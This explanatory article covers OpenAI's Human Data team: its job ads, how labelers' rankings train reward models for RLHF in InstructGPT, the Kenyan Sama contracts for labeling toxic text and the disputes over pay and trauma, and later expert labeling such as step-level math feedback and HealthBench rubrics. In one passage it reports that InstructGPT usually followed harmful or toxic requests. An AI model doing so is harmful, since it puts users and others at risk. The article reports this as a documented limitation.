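# OpenAI's Human Data team and the labor behind RLHF

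## What the Human Data team does and how human ratings train a model

OpenAI builds a language model in two broad stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. A pretrained model can continue a text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. In the second stage, OpenAI adjusts the model, partly with judgments that it pays people to make. These people write example answers, pick the better of two answers, mark text as violent or hateful, or draw up grading criteria. Researchers call them labelers, and OpenAI calls those who write or judge answers AI trainers. OpenAI's Human Data team designs and runs this work, much of it through outside vendors that recruit, pay and manage labelers.

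### The team in its job ads

Most of what outsiders know about the team comes from OpenAI's job ads, which are written to attract applicants. The earliest seems to be *Engineering Manager*, an undated ad for someone to lead a "newly formed Human Data Engineering Team". OpenAI wanted a platform that would meet the whole organization's data needs, and it called data labeling the cornerstone of its work on reliability.

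In a job listing for a *Technical Program Manager, Human Data*, OpenAI described "highly skilled AI teachers" as the key to making its models as accurate as experts. The listing is undated but mentions GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. The new hire would find these experts through universities, student groups and the OpenAI Forum, a community the company runs, and would keep a searchable database of them for colleagues.

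OpenAI's *Operations Specialist, Human Data* (June 2024) describes a team that "creates custom data solutions" for ChatGPT, GPT-4o and the video generator Sora. The team also supplies data to two safety groups: Preparedness, which tests models for catastrophic risks, and Safety Systems. The data covers video, audio, text and "tool actions", the steps a model takes when it operates other software.

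A third description appears by November 2025, in OpenAI's *Program Manager, Human Data COS* (2025). It says the team "turns human feedback into reliable signals for training and evaluation" and covers data campaigns, synthetic data (examples that models generate) and "product-embedded signals". OpenAI did not explain the last phrase. Its *Research Engineer, Human Data* asked for people who can "decode implicit signals from our products", which presumably means inferring users' satisfaction from their behavior, without asking a labeler.

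This sequence is limited evidence of change, because the wordings overlap. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Human Data Campaigns* ad, on the company's site in 2026, mentions GPT-5 but keeps the "custom data" text of 2024. OpenAI had also already listed synthetic data beside human data in the *Engineering Manager* ad. The new element in the 2025 text is product signals, which make ordinary users a source of feedback alongside paid trainers.

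Engineers build the software that collects feedback, handles labeling and runs evaluations. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Research* lists a salary of $230,000 to $385,000 a year for this work. OpenAI offered their managers $300,000 to $450,000 in the oldest ad and $310,000 to $465,000 in OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Human Data* (2025). Most of these jobs also come with equity.

Program managers connect the researchers who want data with the people who produce it. Their duties in OpenAI's job posting *Program Manager, Human Data* are to gather requirements, write the instructions, define success and "calibrate the AI trainers", which means getting different people to apply the same instructions in the same way. They then check the labeled data and send feedback to the trainers. OpenAI asks for one or two years of relevant experience and pays $207,000 to $230,000. An apparently older copy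 of the posting, with the same text, had a range of $125,000 to $180,000. If it is older, the bottom of the range rose by about two thirds.

More senior program managers design whole campaigns. The research program managers in the 2026 ad, with a salary of $239,000 to $328,000, agree with researchers on what data a project needs and how to measure its quality, then leave daily operations to program managers and vendors. An earlier version of the job, in a second ad titled *Technical Program Manager, Human Data*, included reporting on quality, throughput and spending. In a third ad with the same title, the program manager reports to a Head of Human Data Operations. The November 2025 hire, at $240,000 to $310,000, would work alongside that head and, together with the legal, procurement, security and finance departments, negotiate deals with partners and vendors.

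In a job listing probably from 2025, OpenAI said the outcome of the work done by its *Safety Program Manager, Human Data* "will inform deployment decisions", meaning decisions about releasing models. OpenAI restricted the role to U.S. citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum because it might involve technical data under export controls.

At an event for trainers, whose transcript OpenAI (2024) posted in July 2024, the host introduced Mia Glaese, formerly of Google DeepMind, as head of human data. Spencer Papay, a technical program manager who had worked at the labeling company Scale AI, said that researchers sent him perhaps four or five requests a week for expert trainers. Many of the smaller projects used between five and fifteen people. Candidates answered screening questions and then usually took an assessment. Once on a project, they could ask researchers questions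 during office hours. The host called the trainers' pay "more than competitive in the industry" but gave no figure, although OpenAI has advertised what it pays the managers of this work. By February 2026, according to Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* (2026), Glaese was a vice president of research in charge of the human data and alignment teams and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The job ads do not give the Human Data team's size, how many vacancies OpenAI filled, or what it paid the people it hired. In one of them OpenAI called Human Data "a core part of the Research organization" but gave no founding date, so nobody can tell from the ads whether a team of this name existed when OpenAI bought labeling of toxic text in Kenya in 2021 and 2022. The "newly formed" engineering group must date from about the time of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 or later, since OpenAI mentions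 the product in the ad, but OpenAI describes the wider Human Data team there as already in place. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described their own large labeling project as the work of OpenAI's Alignment team, so at least some of this work belonged to a different team at the time.

### Three steps from ratings to a model

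That paper is also the fullest account of how OpenAI used labelers' judgments to train a model. It describes InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to give the answers that people would probably prefer. People cannot read every answer the model produces during training, so a second model learns to predict their judgments, and those predictions are used instead.

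In the first step, a labeler receives a prompt, such as a request for a story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal, and writes a good answer, called a demonstration. OpenAI then trains GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations by making the labeler's words more probable, a procedure called supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts and went through the data sixteen times. By the usual statistical measure, the model began to overfit after the first pass, but they continued because human ratings of its answers kept improving.

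In the second step labelers compare. The model writes between four and nine answers to one prompt, and a labeler ranks them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six, so one sitting yields many comparisons. About 33,000 prompts went into this step. The comparisons train the reward model, which takes in a prompt x and an answer y and puts out a single number, the score r(x, y). For each pair, training tries to make the following quantity small, where y⁺ is the answer that the labeler preferred and y⁻ the other one:

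loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If the reward model scores one answer 2 and another 1, the gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeler will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. With no gap the prediction is 50%, and with a gap of 2 it is 88%. If the labeler did prefer the first answer, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler preferred the second, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order. The loss for a wrong prediction is much larger when the model gave that prediction a high probability.

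The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point by shifting the scores until the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. They also had to keep all the pairs from one ranking together during training. When they shuffled the pairs into one dataset, each answer appeared several times in a single pass, and the reward model overfitted.

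The third step is the reinforcement learning, and it needs no new human labels. The model from the first step receives one of about 31,000 prompts and writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this would drive the model toward whatever earns a high score, including odd answers of a kind that no labeler ever saw. To hold it back, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty, so that training maximizes

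r(x, y) − β · log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

where p(y) is the probability that the model now gives the answer, p₀(y) is the probability that it gave the answer after the first step, and β sets how strict the penalty is. An answer that has become ten times as likely costs 2.3 times β. In the version that they named InstructGPT they added one more ingredient, some continued practice on GPT-3's original pretraining text. Without it the model lost ground on several standard language tests.

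OpenAI can repeat the second and third steps using new comparisons of the newest model's answers, but most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were of answers from models that had been through only the first step. The human work cost little compared with pretraining. The two fine-tuning stages of the largest model also took far less computation, at 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself.

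### From simulated robots to web search

Before OpenAI used this method to train chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which the machine came closer to the goal. These choices trained a reward model, and about 900 of them were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code but easy to recognize.

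The method was first applied to language models in 2019. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues then used it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) to improve summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI developed its way of working with labelers during this project. The researchers recruited labelers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. They gave the labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking whether the labelers' choices matched their own. Ouyang and colleagues later adopted this close contact with labelers and much of the training recipe, including the form of the loss and the penalty.

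*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to questions that require research. Labelers showed GPT-3 how to search the web in a text-based browser, then compared answers that came with references. Human judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. In the oldest Human Data ad, OpenAI names web browsing as one of two uses for trainers' data. The other is instruction-following, the subject of the InstructGPT paper.

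### Forty contractors and InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Applicants took a screening test of how well they spotted and handled sensitive or harmful text, and the researchers also checked how often an applicant's labels agreed with their own. Most of the people who passed spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers kept the group small so that they could talk with the labelers, who worked on the task full-time.

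The prompts came mainly from customers who had tried earlier versions of the models on a test page, where a recurring notice said that OpenAI might train on their data. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from each user and filtered out personal details. Labelers wrote the earliest prompts themselves, because the first InstructGPT models needed instructions to learn from before customers could try them. They made up some of these prompts freely and based others on uses that people had described when they joined the waiting list. Nearly 46% of the customer prompts asked the model to generate text, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. More than 96% of the data was in English.

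The trained labelers agreed with each other about which answer was better 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues called this quite high for such a complex task, and it matches the 73% agreement among the researchers themselves in the summarization project. Still, choosing at random would produce about 50% agreement, and the labelers disagreed on more than a quarter of the comparisons. To save money, Ouyang's team had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the reward model usually learned one person's opinion, with no sign of whether another labeler would have shared it. The reward model predicted the choices of the labelers it had learned from 72.4% of the time, about as well as one labeler predicts another.

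The training worked very well by the labelers' own judgment. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the labelers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. They also preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 that the researchers had fine-tuned on two large public collections of language tasks, choosing it 78% of the time over the FLAN version and 79% over the T0 version. Those collections consist largely of tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification, whereas customers mostly wanted writing and ideas.

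Labelers might prefer InstructGPT because it was trained to their own taste. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues recruited other labelers through the same two vendors. These labelers had produced no training data and taken no screening test, but they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original labelers. The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the labelers and used them to predict the choices of the rest. The models were 69.6% accurate, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. These results are decent evidence that others share the labelers' preferences, at least among people the same two vendors could supply. The tests don't address whether such a group's preferences should steer a model for everyone.

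InstructGPT's answers were also more factual than GPT-3's. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the given text, such as summaries, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often, although the smallest model did slightly worse than its GPT-3 counterpart.

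InstructGPT's improvements on toxicity were small and depended on the prompt. When the researchers told both models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that instruction the advantage disappeared. When they explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT followed that instruction too, and its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The model that had learned only from demonstrations was the least toxic, but labelers ranked its answers lowest, possibly because they were very short or broken.

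InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two sets of paired sentences that differ in details such as gender, and measured whether a model assigned a higher probability to one sentence of a pair than to the other. An instruction to be respectful made InstructGPT more biased by this measure. They thought that such instructions might make the model more certain of its outputs, whether or not those outputs were stereotyped.

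Some faults probably began with the instructions to labelers. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts. They suspected that labelers had therefore favored hedged answers and that the reward model had learned this preference. A sentence in a labeling guide can thus change how a model answers every user, which partly explains why OpenAI pays program managers well to write these guides.

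Under the instructions, labelers also put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful. The researchers asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. As a result, InstructGPT in most cases did what the user asked even if harm could follow, which Ouyang and colleagues called perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. OpenAI was also building a separate filter to catch harmful text, and it needed people to read and label that text.

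## Labeling toxic text in Kenya for OpenAI's content filter

The filter is a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be hateful, violent or otherwise harmful. OpenAI uses such classifiers to check what ChatGPT writes before a user sees it and to remove harmful text from the data on which later models train. To build one, OpenAI needs people to sort texts into categories, which is a different job from comparing answers for RLHF. News reports often merge the two. Musau (2023), in *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*, wrote of the Kenyan workers who "built" ChatGPT, though those workers were mainly training its filter.

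### How OpenAI trained the classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built its classifier by adapting a GPT model to score text in eight categories. Five are broad: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover the worst cases: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats, and extremely graphic violence. Labelers also had to recognize harmless text on the same subjects, such as sex education or hate speech quoted for commentary.

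Most of what customers type is harmless. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so someone reading prompts at random would go through nearly 6,000 for each such threat. Markov and colleagues therefore used active learning, in which the classifier's scores help determine what people label next. The current version of the classifier scores a large random sample of customers' text, with personal details masked. Labelers then receive some texts picked at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 50%, where its classification is least certain. OpenAI retrains the classifier on the new labels and repeats the process.

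The researchers compared active learning with purely random selection. Both versions started from the same 6,000 labeled examples and went through three rounds, each adding about 2,000 texts from a pool of 500,000. Of the texts chosen at random, 3.4% received at least one harmful label, compared with about 40% of those chosen by active learning. The classifier improved more with active learning in every category, but labelers also read about twelve times as many harmful texts in a batch of the same size.

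OpenAI's researchers met regularly with labelers to settle borderline cases, then rewrote the instructions. They found that simple accuracy was a poor way to audit the work, because a labeler who marked everything as safe would nearly always be right. For each category, auditors checked ten texts that labelers had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier had flagged as probably harmful.

The labels greatly improved the classifier. When trained on public and synthetic examples, it scored only 0.09 for self-harm on a measure where 1 means finding every harmful text without false alarms. After the researchers added 60,000 labeled texts from customers, that score rose to 0.62, and the score for hate rose from 0.55 to 0.84. GPT-3 could write extra examples for rare categories, but adding many of them without human checking made the classifier worse. OpenAI offers the classifier to other developers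 through its Moderation API, and *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) describes a later version that also accepts images.

### The Sama contracts

In January 2023, the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of text passages to Kenya for labeling, starting in November 2021. The vendor was Sama, also known as Samasource, a San Francisco company that markets itself as an "ethical AI" business. Perrigo had read hundreds of pages of internal documents from both companies, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project. All four spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods.

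The documents show that OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Sama divided around three dozen workers into three teams, which labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

Most of the workers were junior labelers, called agents. Three employees said agents earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus a bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit and commission for meeting targets. After tax, an agent earned $1.32 to $1.44 an hour. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, could earn up to $2.

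These labels probably trained the classifier in the 2022 paper, but this has not been proven. OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT, and had helped remove toxic text from training data. The three teams' subjects match three of the paper's five broad categories, and the paper appeared five months after Sama's last delivery. But Markov and colleagues mention "data vendors" without naming Sama, and OpenAI may also have used other companies.

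Sama and OpenAI disputed much of what the workers told Perrigo:

| | Workers' account | Sama's reply | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | OpenAI set no productivity targets |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Sama was responsible for pay |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers were offered only group sessions, and one said Sama repeatedly refused individual ones | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time | Sama was responsible; OpenAI had understood that individual counseling was available and that workers could refuse tasks without penalty |

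These figures imply different rates of pay per passage. By the workers' account, an agent took home $12 to $13 for a shift, or 5 to 9 cents a passage. By Sama's numbers, the rate was 19 to 48 cents, but the company declined to say which jobs paid near the top of its range, so the lower figure is probably closer to an agent's pay. Agents had two to four minutes per passage by the workers' account and nearly eight by Sama's. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000.

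OpenAI said the contracts were ultimately worth about $150,000, enough for 12,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. That would produce about 93,000 labels at Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift, or 200,000 to 333,000 at the workers' figure of 150 to 250. Perrigo's "tens of thousands" of passages fits Sama's figure better, unless several people labeled each passage or the workers regularly missed their targets. This rough estimate does not show that the workers were wrong about the targets.

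The disagreement over pay is partly about who received the money. OpenAI told the news site TheWrap that it believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour. Richard Mathenge, who led one of the teams, said that he and his colleagues earned about $1 an hour, and sometimes less. Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. Workers took home between a tenth and a sixth of the $12.50, according to Perrigo's figures.

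### Why the work stopped early

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot for a separate OpenAI project, collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents each. Some were illegal under U.S. law, and a billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only in additional instructions sent after the pilot began. Sama said it then ended the pilot and gave notice that it would end all its other work for OpenAI. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted images in the child sexual abuse category and had not opened the files, so it could not confirm what they contained.

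Four Sama employees told Perrigo that their managers had given them another reason, the publicity from his investigation of Sama's work for Facebook. TIME had published that investigation on February 14. Moderators on the Facebook project watched videos of killings and abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days after the article appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The two reasons could both be true. Publicity probably affected at least the timing, because her message came so soon after the article, but illegal images would have been reason enough to stop.

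Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end. It moved most of the workers to other projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they did not want to expose staff to such content again, the staff answered that the work was how they provided for their families.

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would give up content moderation and language work. It let a $3.9 million contract with Facebook lapse, eliminating about 200 jobs in Nairobi, and completed its exit that March. A spokesperson later told a Kenyan newspaper that Sama "did not complete its pilot project with OpenAI" (Wangari, 2024, *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*). That may be true of the image work, but Sama had also spent months labeling text for OpenAI.

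### What the workers said and did afterwards

Several workers later spoke under their own names. Mathenge told Wangari that his team had to get through 250 to 350 pages a day, more than the targets reported in TIME, and that much of the text was about child abuse. When he came home and saw children playing, he imagined that they had been abused. His former colleague Kings Korodi said he began to dream about what he had read and bought antidepressants he could afford.

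In a *Q&A* with the Columbia Journalism Review (2023), Perrigo recalled wondering how reading alone could harm the workers. He was used to talking to moderators who watched videos. One source told him that after weeks of such reading the content "seeps into your brain". The accounts of harm come from the workers, but they are consistent with each other and with what Facebook's moderators have reported.

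In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who had worked for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed the first content moderators' union in Africa, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. One of its founders was Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst on Mathenge's team.

Two months later Okinyi, Mathenge and two other former Sama workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate both companies. They said nobody had told them what the work involved before they took it, they received no psychological support during the contract, and Sama let them go without paying all it owed. They also wanted the law to treat exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard and to protect outsourced workers, Nairobi News reported in *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content*. They had not sued either company.

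The petitioners' claim that they received no support goes further than the accounts in TIME, where workers described some counseling, though too little. Their claim about disclosure is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's account. Markov and colleagues wrote that counselors vetted all annotators, that annotators learned of the risks before agreeing to the work, and that they could leave at any point. If that passage covers the Sama teams, either the petitioners or OpenAI's researchers were mistaken about what happened in Nairobi. In ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*, an OpenAI spokesperson called the work challenging and immensely valuable and said the company had its own wellness standards for annotators, but did not address the specific claims.

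The petition seems to have achieved little. The Kenyan National Assembly's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) lists no petition about OpenAI or Sama among those that members heard between July and late November 2023, so this one either came before them later or never did. A petition to ban TikTok, which they heard in August 2023, got a committee report the next year. When the head of the Assembly's technology committee toured Sama's offices in April 2024, the committee promised reforms to win Kenya more outsourcing business, according to *ICT committee wants digital reforms, in talks over BPO market opportunity* (Adar, 2024).

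The next month, nearly 100 data labelers and content moderators, most of them Kenyan, published an open letter to U.S. President Joe Biden as Kenya's president visited Washington. Some had worked on OpenAI's models. The signatories compared their conditions to modern slavery and asked Biden to hold American technology companies to account.

### Lawsuits and the outsourcing bill

In the main court cases, former Facebook moderators are suing Meta and Sama over pay, dismissals and mental health care. In September 2024 a Kenyan court confirmed that they could sue in Kenya. The cases went back to the labor court, which had not tried them when The Standard published *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*. A judgment against Meta could help people who labeled text for OpenAI by showing that a foreign client can be liable to a vendor's employees.

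A bill in parliament, introduced by Senator Aaron Cheruiyot two months after the ruling, could close that route. Clause 10 of the bill, which amends business law, would make the local outsourcing company solely liable for workers' claims. Under such a rule, the Sama teams could have brought claims against Sama but not OpenAI. In The Standard's *Fury erupts over Bill silencing tech workers' rights*, Cheruiyot argues that Kenyan labor law would still protect workers.

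The Senate passed the bill, and 36 workers and campaigners went to court to stop it. In June 2026, a High Court judge dismissed their case as premature because the bill was not yet law (Lawi, 2026, *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill*). By July the bill was before the National Assembly, and labor leaders wanted clauses 10, 11 and 12 changed (Kipruto, 2026, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*). The unions fared better in a June case about farm workers, in which the labor court ruled that outsourced workers may join the union of their choice (The Standard, 2026, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*).

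### Was the work fair?

OpenAI had said that it tried to meet outside standards. Markov and colleagues cited 2021 guidance from the Partnership on AI, a coalition that OpenAI belongs to, as good practice for buying labeling services. Fairwork, a research project at the University of Oxford, has a more recent standard that scores companies on ten points covering pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Fairwork (2025) has applied it to Sama.

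Fairwork initially gave Sama no points in 2023, then five after Sama made 24 changes or commitments. In 2025 Sama scored three, partly because Fairwork could not confirm that it had kept seven of those commitments. The researchers interviewed 32 workers, who were not chosen to be representative, and a missing point means only that the researchers lacked enough evidence to award it. Both assessments came after Sama had given up content moderation, so they are better evidence about Sama as an employer than about the OpenAI project.

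Pay on that project had mixed results by the same standard. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Agents took home less than that, but their figure is after tax, so the comparison is imperfect. Fairwork also asks for a living wage, and it judged Sama's 2025 minimum of 30,805 shillings a month too low for a worker with dependents. An agent on the OpenAI project earned about 29,600 shillings with the bonus, when prices were lower. It is hard to say whether that was enough, but the basic salary of 21,000 probably was not.

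The case against the project is stronger on safety. Fairwork requires employers to warn people about violent content before they accept a job and to protect them from the trauma it can cause. If the petitioners' account is right, Sama failed the first requirement. The counseling that workers described to TIME suggests it also failed the second, even if therapists were officially available.

Defenders of such jobs usually say that they pay reasonably by local standards and that the alternative may be no job. This deserves some weight, since Sama hired from Nairobi's poorest districts, including 500 people from the Kibera slum, according to Longreads, and its workers objected when it canceled the OpenAI project. But the defense is strongest as a response to the complaint about wages, and it does not justify keeping applicants from knowing what they would be reading.

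The project would still have been affordable with better pay. Doubling an agent's take-home pay would have added roughly $1.40 to the $12.50 hourly rate, or about $17,000 over 12,000 hours, not counting tax. OpenAI was in talks about a $29 billion valuation when TIME published its investigation.

Perrigo thought that OpenAI was right to build the filter and that the fault lay in how the vendor handled the work. In the CJR interview, he also discussed OpenAI's report that GPT-4 could moderate content about as well as people. He said this would spare workers from reading toxic text, but those who had done that work would lose their jobs and gain nothing from the technology.

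## From general labelers to paid experts

In the second half of 2022, after the work with Sama had ended, OpenAI hired contractors on a much larger scale, this time to help train its models directly. Albergotti and Matsakis (2023) reported in *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete*, an article for the news site Semafor, that OpenAI had taken on about 1,000 remote contractors in six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe, compared with about 40 who had worked on InstructGPT.

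Around 60% of the new group labeled data. The other 40% were programmers, who produced examples to teach a model software engineering. One developer in South America described a five-hour, unpaid test for the job. He had to explain in written English how he would approach a coding problem, and then solve it. If he found a bug, OpenAI wanted him to explain what was wrong and how to correct it, as well as fix it. OpenAI was presumably willing to pay for such explanations because code on the internet rarely includes them.

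General labelers in the United States earned much less than programmers usually do. NBC News interviewed two of OpenAI's contractors for *ChatGPT is powered by these contractors making $15 an hour* (Ingram, 2023). The work paid at least $15 an hour, without benefits. One of them, Alexej Savreux of Kansas City, called himself and his colleagues "grunt workers" but said AI language systems could not exist without them. He also credited the work with helping him out of homelessness. OpenAI found some trainers through the outsourcing company Invisible Technologies, so they could correct ChatGPT for months without being on OpenAI's payroll.

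### Marking every step of a solution

A labeler with no special training can often tell which of two stories is better. A long mathematical solution is harder to judge, because it may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning or go wrong in a single line. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tried process supervision, in which labelers give feedback on each step. The usual alternative, outcome supervision, uses only the final answer.

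The labelers read a model's solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They used neutral for ambiguous steps, such as those that were technically valid but misleading. For most of the project, they stopped labeling a solution at its first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

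These labels trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step is correct. To score a whole solution, the researchers multiplied the probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a solution has three steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40. Its score is their product, about 0.38, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. The researchers acknowledged that long solutions also tend to score a little lower under this formula. For example, a solution with twenty steps at 0.97 each scores only 0.54.

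For the main test, a model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and a reward model picked one solution per problem. The reward model trained on steps picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. The most common answer was right 69.6% of the time.

This comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions. The researchers had deliberately sent labelers many solutions that a reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. They estimated that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful for training as it would have been without such selection. So they ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of feedback covered the same solutions, and their best reward model supplied the labels instead of people. Process supervision again did better, which makes it likely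 that the step labels themselves helped.

Step labels are expensive, though, because someone who understands the mathematics has to read the steps, whereas a computer can check the final answers to these problems. The method therefore increased OpenAI's need for skilled labelers. It also works best where people can agree on what a correct step is, which is harder for much of what users ask ChatGPT about than it is for algebra.

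### Doctors, bankers and red teamers

OpenAI had already paid specialists to look for dangers in its models, including more than 50 who tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. That September it opened the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of outside experts who try to make models fail. It invited applicants from fields such as chemistry, law, medicine and cybersecurity, and said members might contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI pays members for projects and can require them to sign confidentiality agreements. While Sama's agents sorted texts that already existed, a chemist on one of these projects invents the questions and judges whether the model's answers would help someone do harm.

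In *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI asked doctors to write down what a good answer should contain. The project involved 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. They wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations, most of them synthetic, and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. The result is a rubric for each conversation. A model, GPT-4.1, then reads an answer, decides which criteria it meets and computes

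score = points for all criteria met / sum of all positive points

Take an invented case. A user writes that her father's face has suddenly drooped and his speech is slurred, and asks whether to let him sleep it off. A doctor might write four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Met by the answer? |
|---|---:|---|
| Tells her to call emergency services now | +10 | Yes |
| Tells her to note when the symptoms began | +5 | No |
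| Uses short, plain sentences | +3 | Yes |
| Recommends giving him aspirin | −8 | Yes |

The answer earns 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 points out of a possible 18, or 28%. Without the advice about aspirin, which can be dangerous if the stroke is caused by bleeding, it would have scored 72%. A comparison would show only that a doctor preferred one answer to another. The rubric also records why, and OpenAI can reuse it on every later model without consulting the doctor again.

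The grading still depends on how a model reads the criteria. Arora and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors' judgments about as well as the doctors agreed with each other. That is reassuring about the grader, but the doctors often disagreed, so it is less reassuring about whether medical questions have firm answers. The researchers relied on agreement among several physicians for 34 especially important criteria, while many of the others rest on the judgment of the doctor who wrote them.

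HealthBench is a test, but a rubric can also be used to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, so expert criteria can shape a model directly. OpenAI has since paid for similar work in other professions. *GDPval* (2025) used tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. Others in the same field compared the models' work with a professional's without knowing which was which. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models for Project Mercury.

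Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a vendor, had asked contractors to upload documents they had produced in other jobs, after removing confidential details. Contractors therefore have to decide what their employers would consider confidential, which seems like a lot of responsibility for hourly workers.

### The break with Scale AI

Scale AI, one of the vendors used for InstructGPT, also ran Remotasks, a platform where people in poorer countries did small labeling jobs. In 2023 the Washington Post interviewed 36 Remotasks freelancers in the Philippines, and all but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or canceled payments. Scale said such problems were rare. In March 2024, Remotasks stopped offering work in Kenya and several other countries at short notice, according to the news site Rest of World.

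These reports do not establish that the workers they describe were labeling data for OpenAI. OpenAI was one of Scale's best-known clients, but Scale also labeled images for makers of self-driving cars and served Google, Meta and others, and its workers often did not know whose project they were on. OpenAI's own papers document that Scale found contractors for OpenAI's research, but they do not connect the unpaid work in the Philippines to the company.

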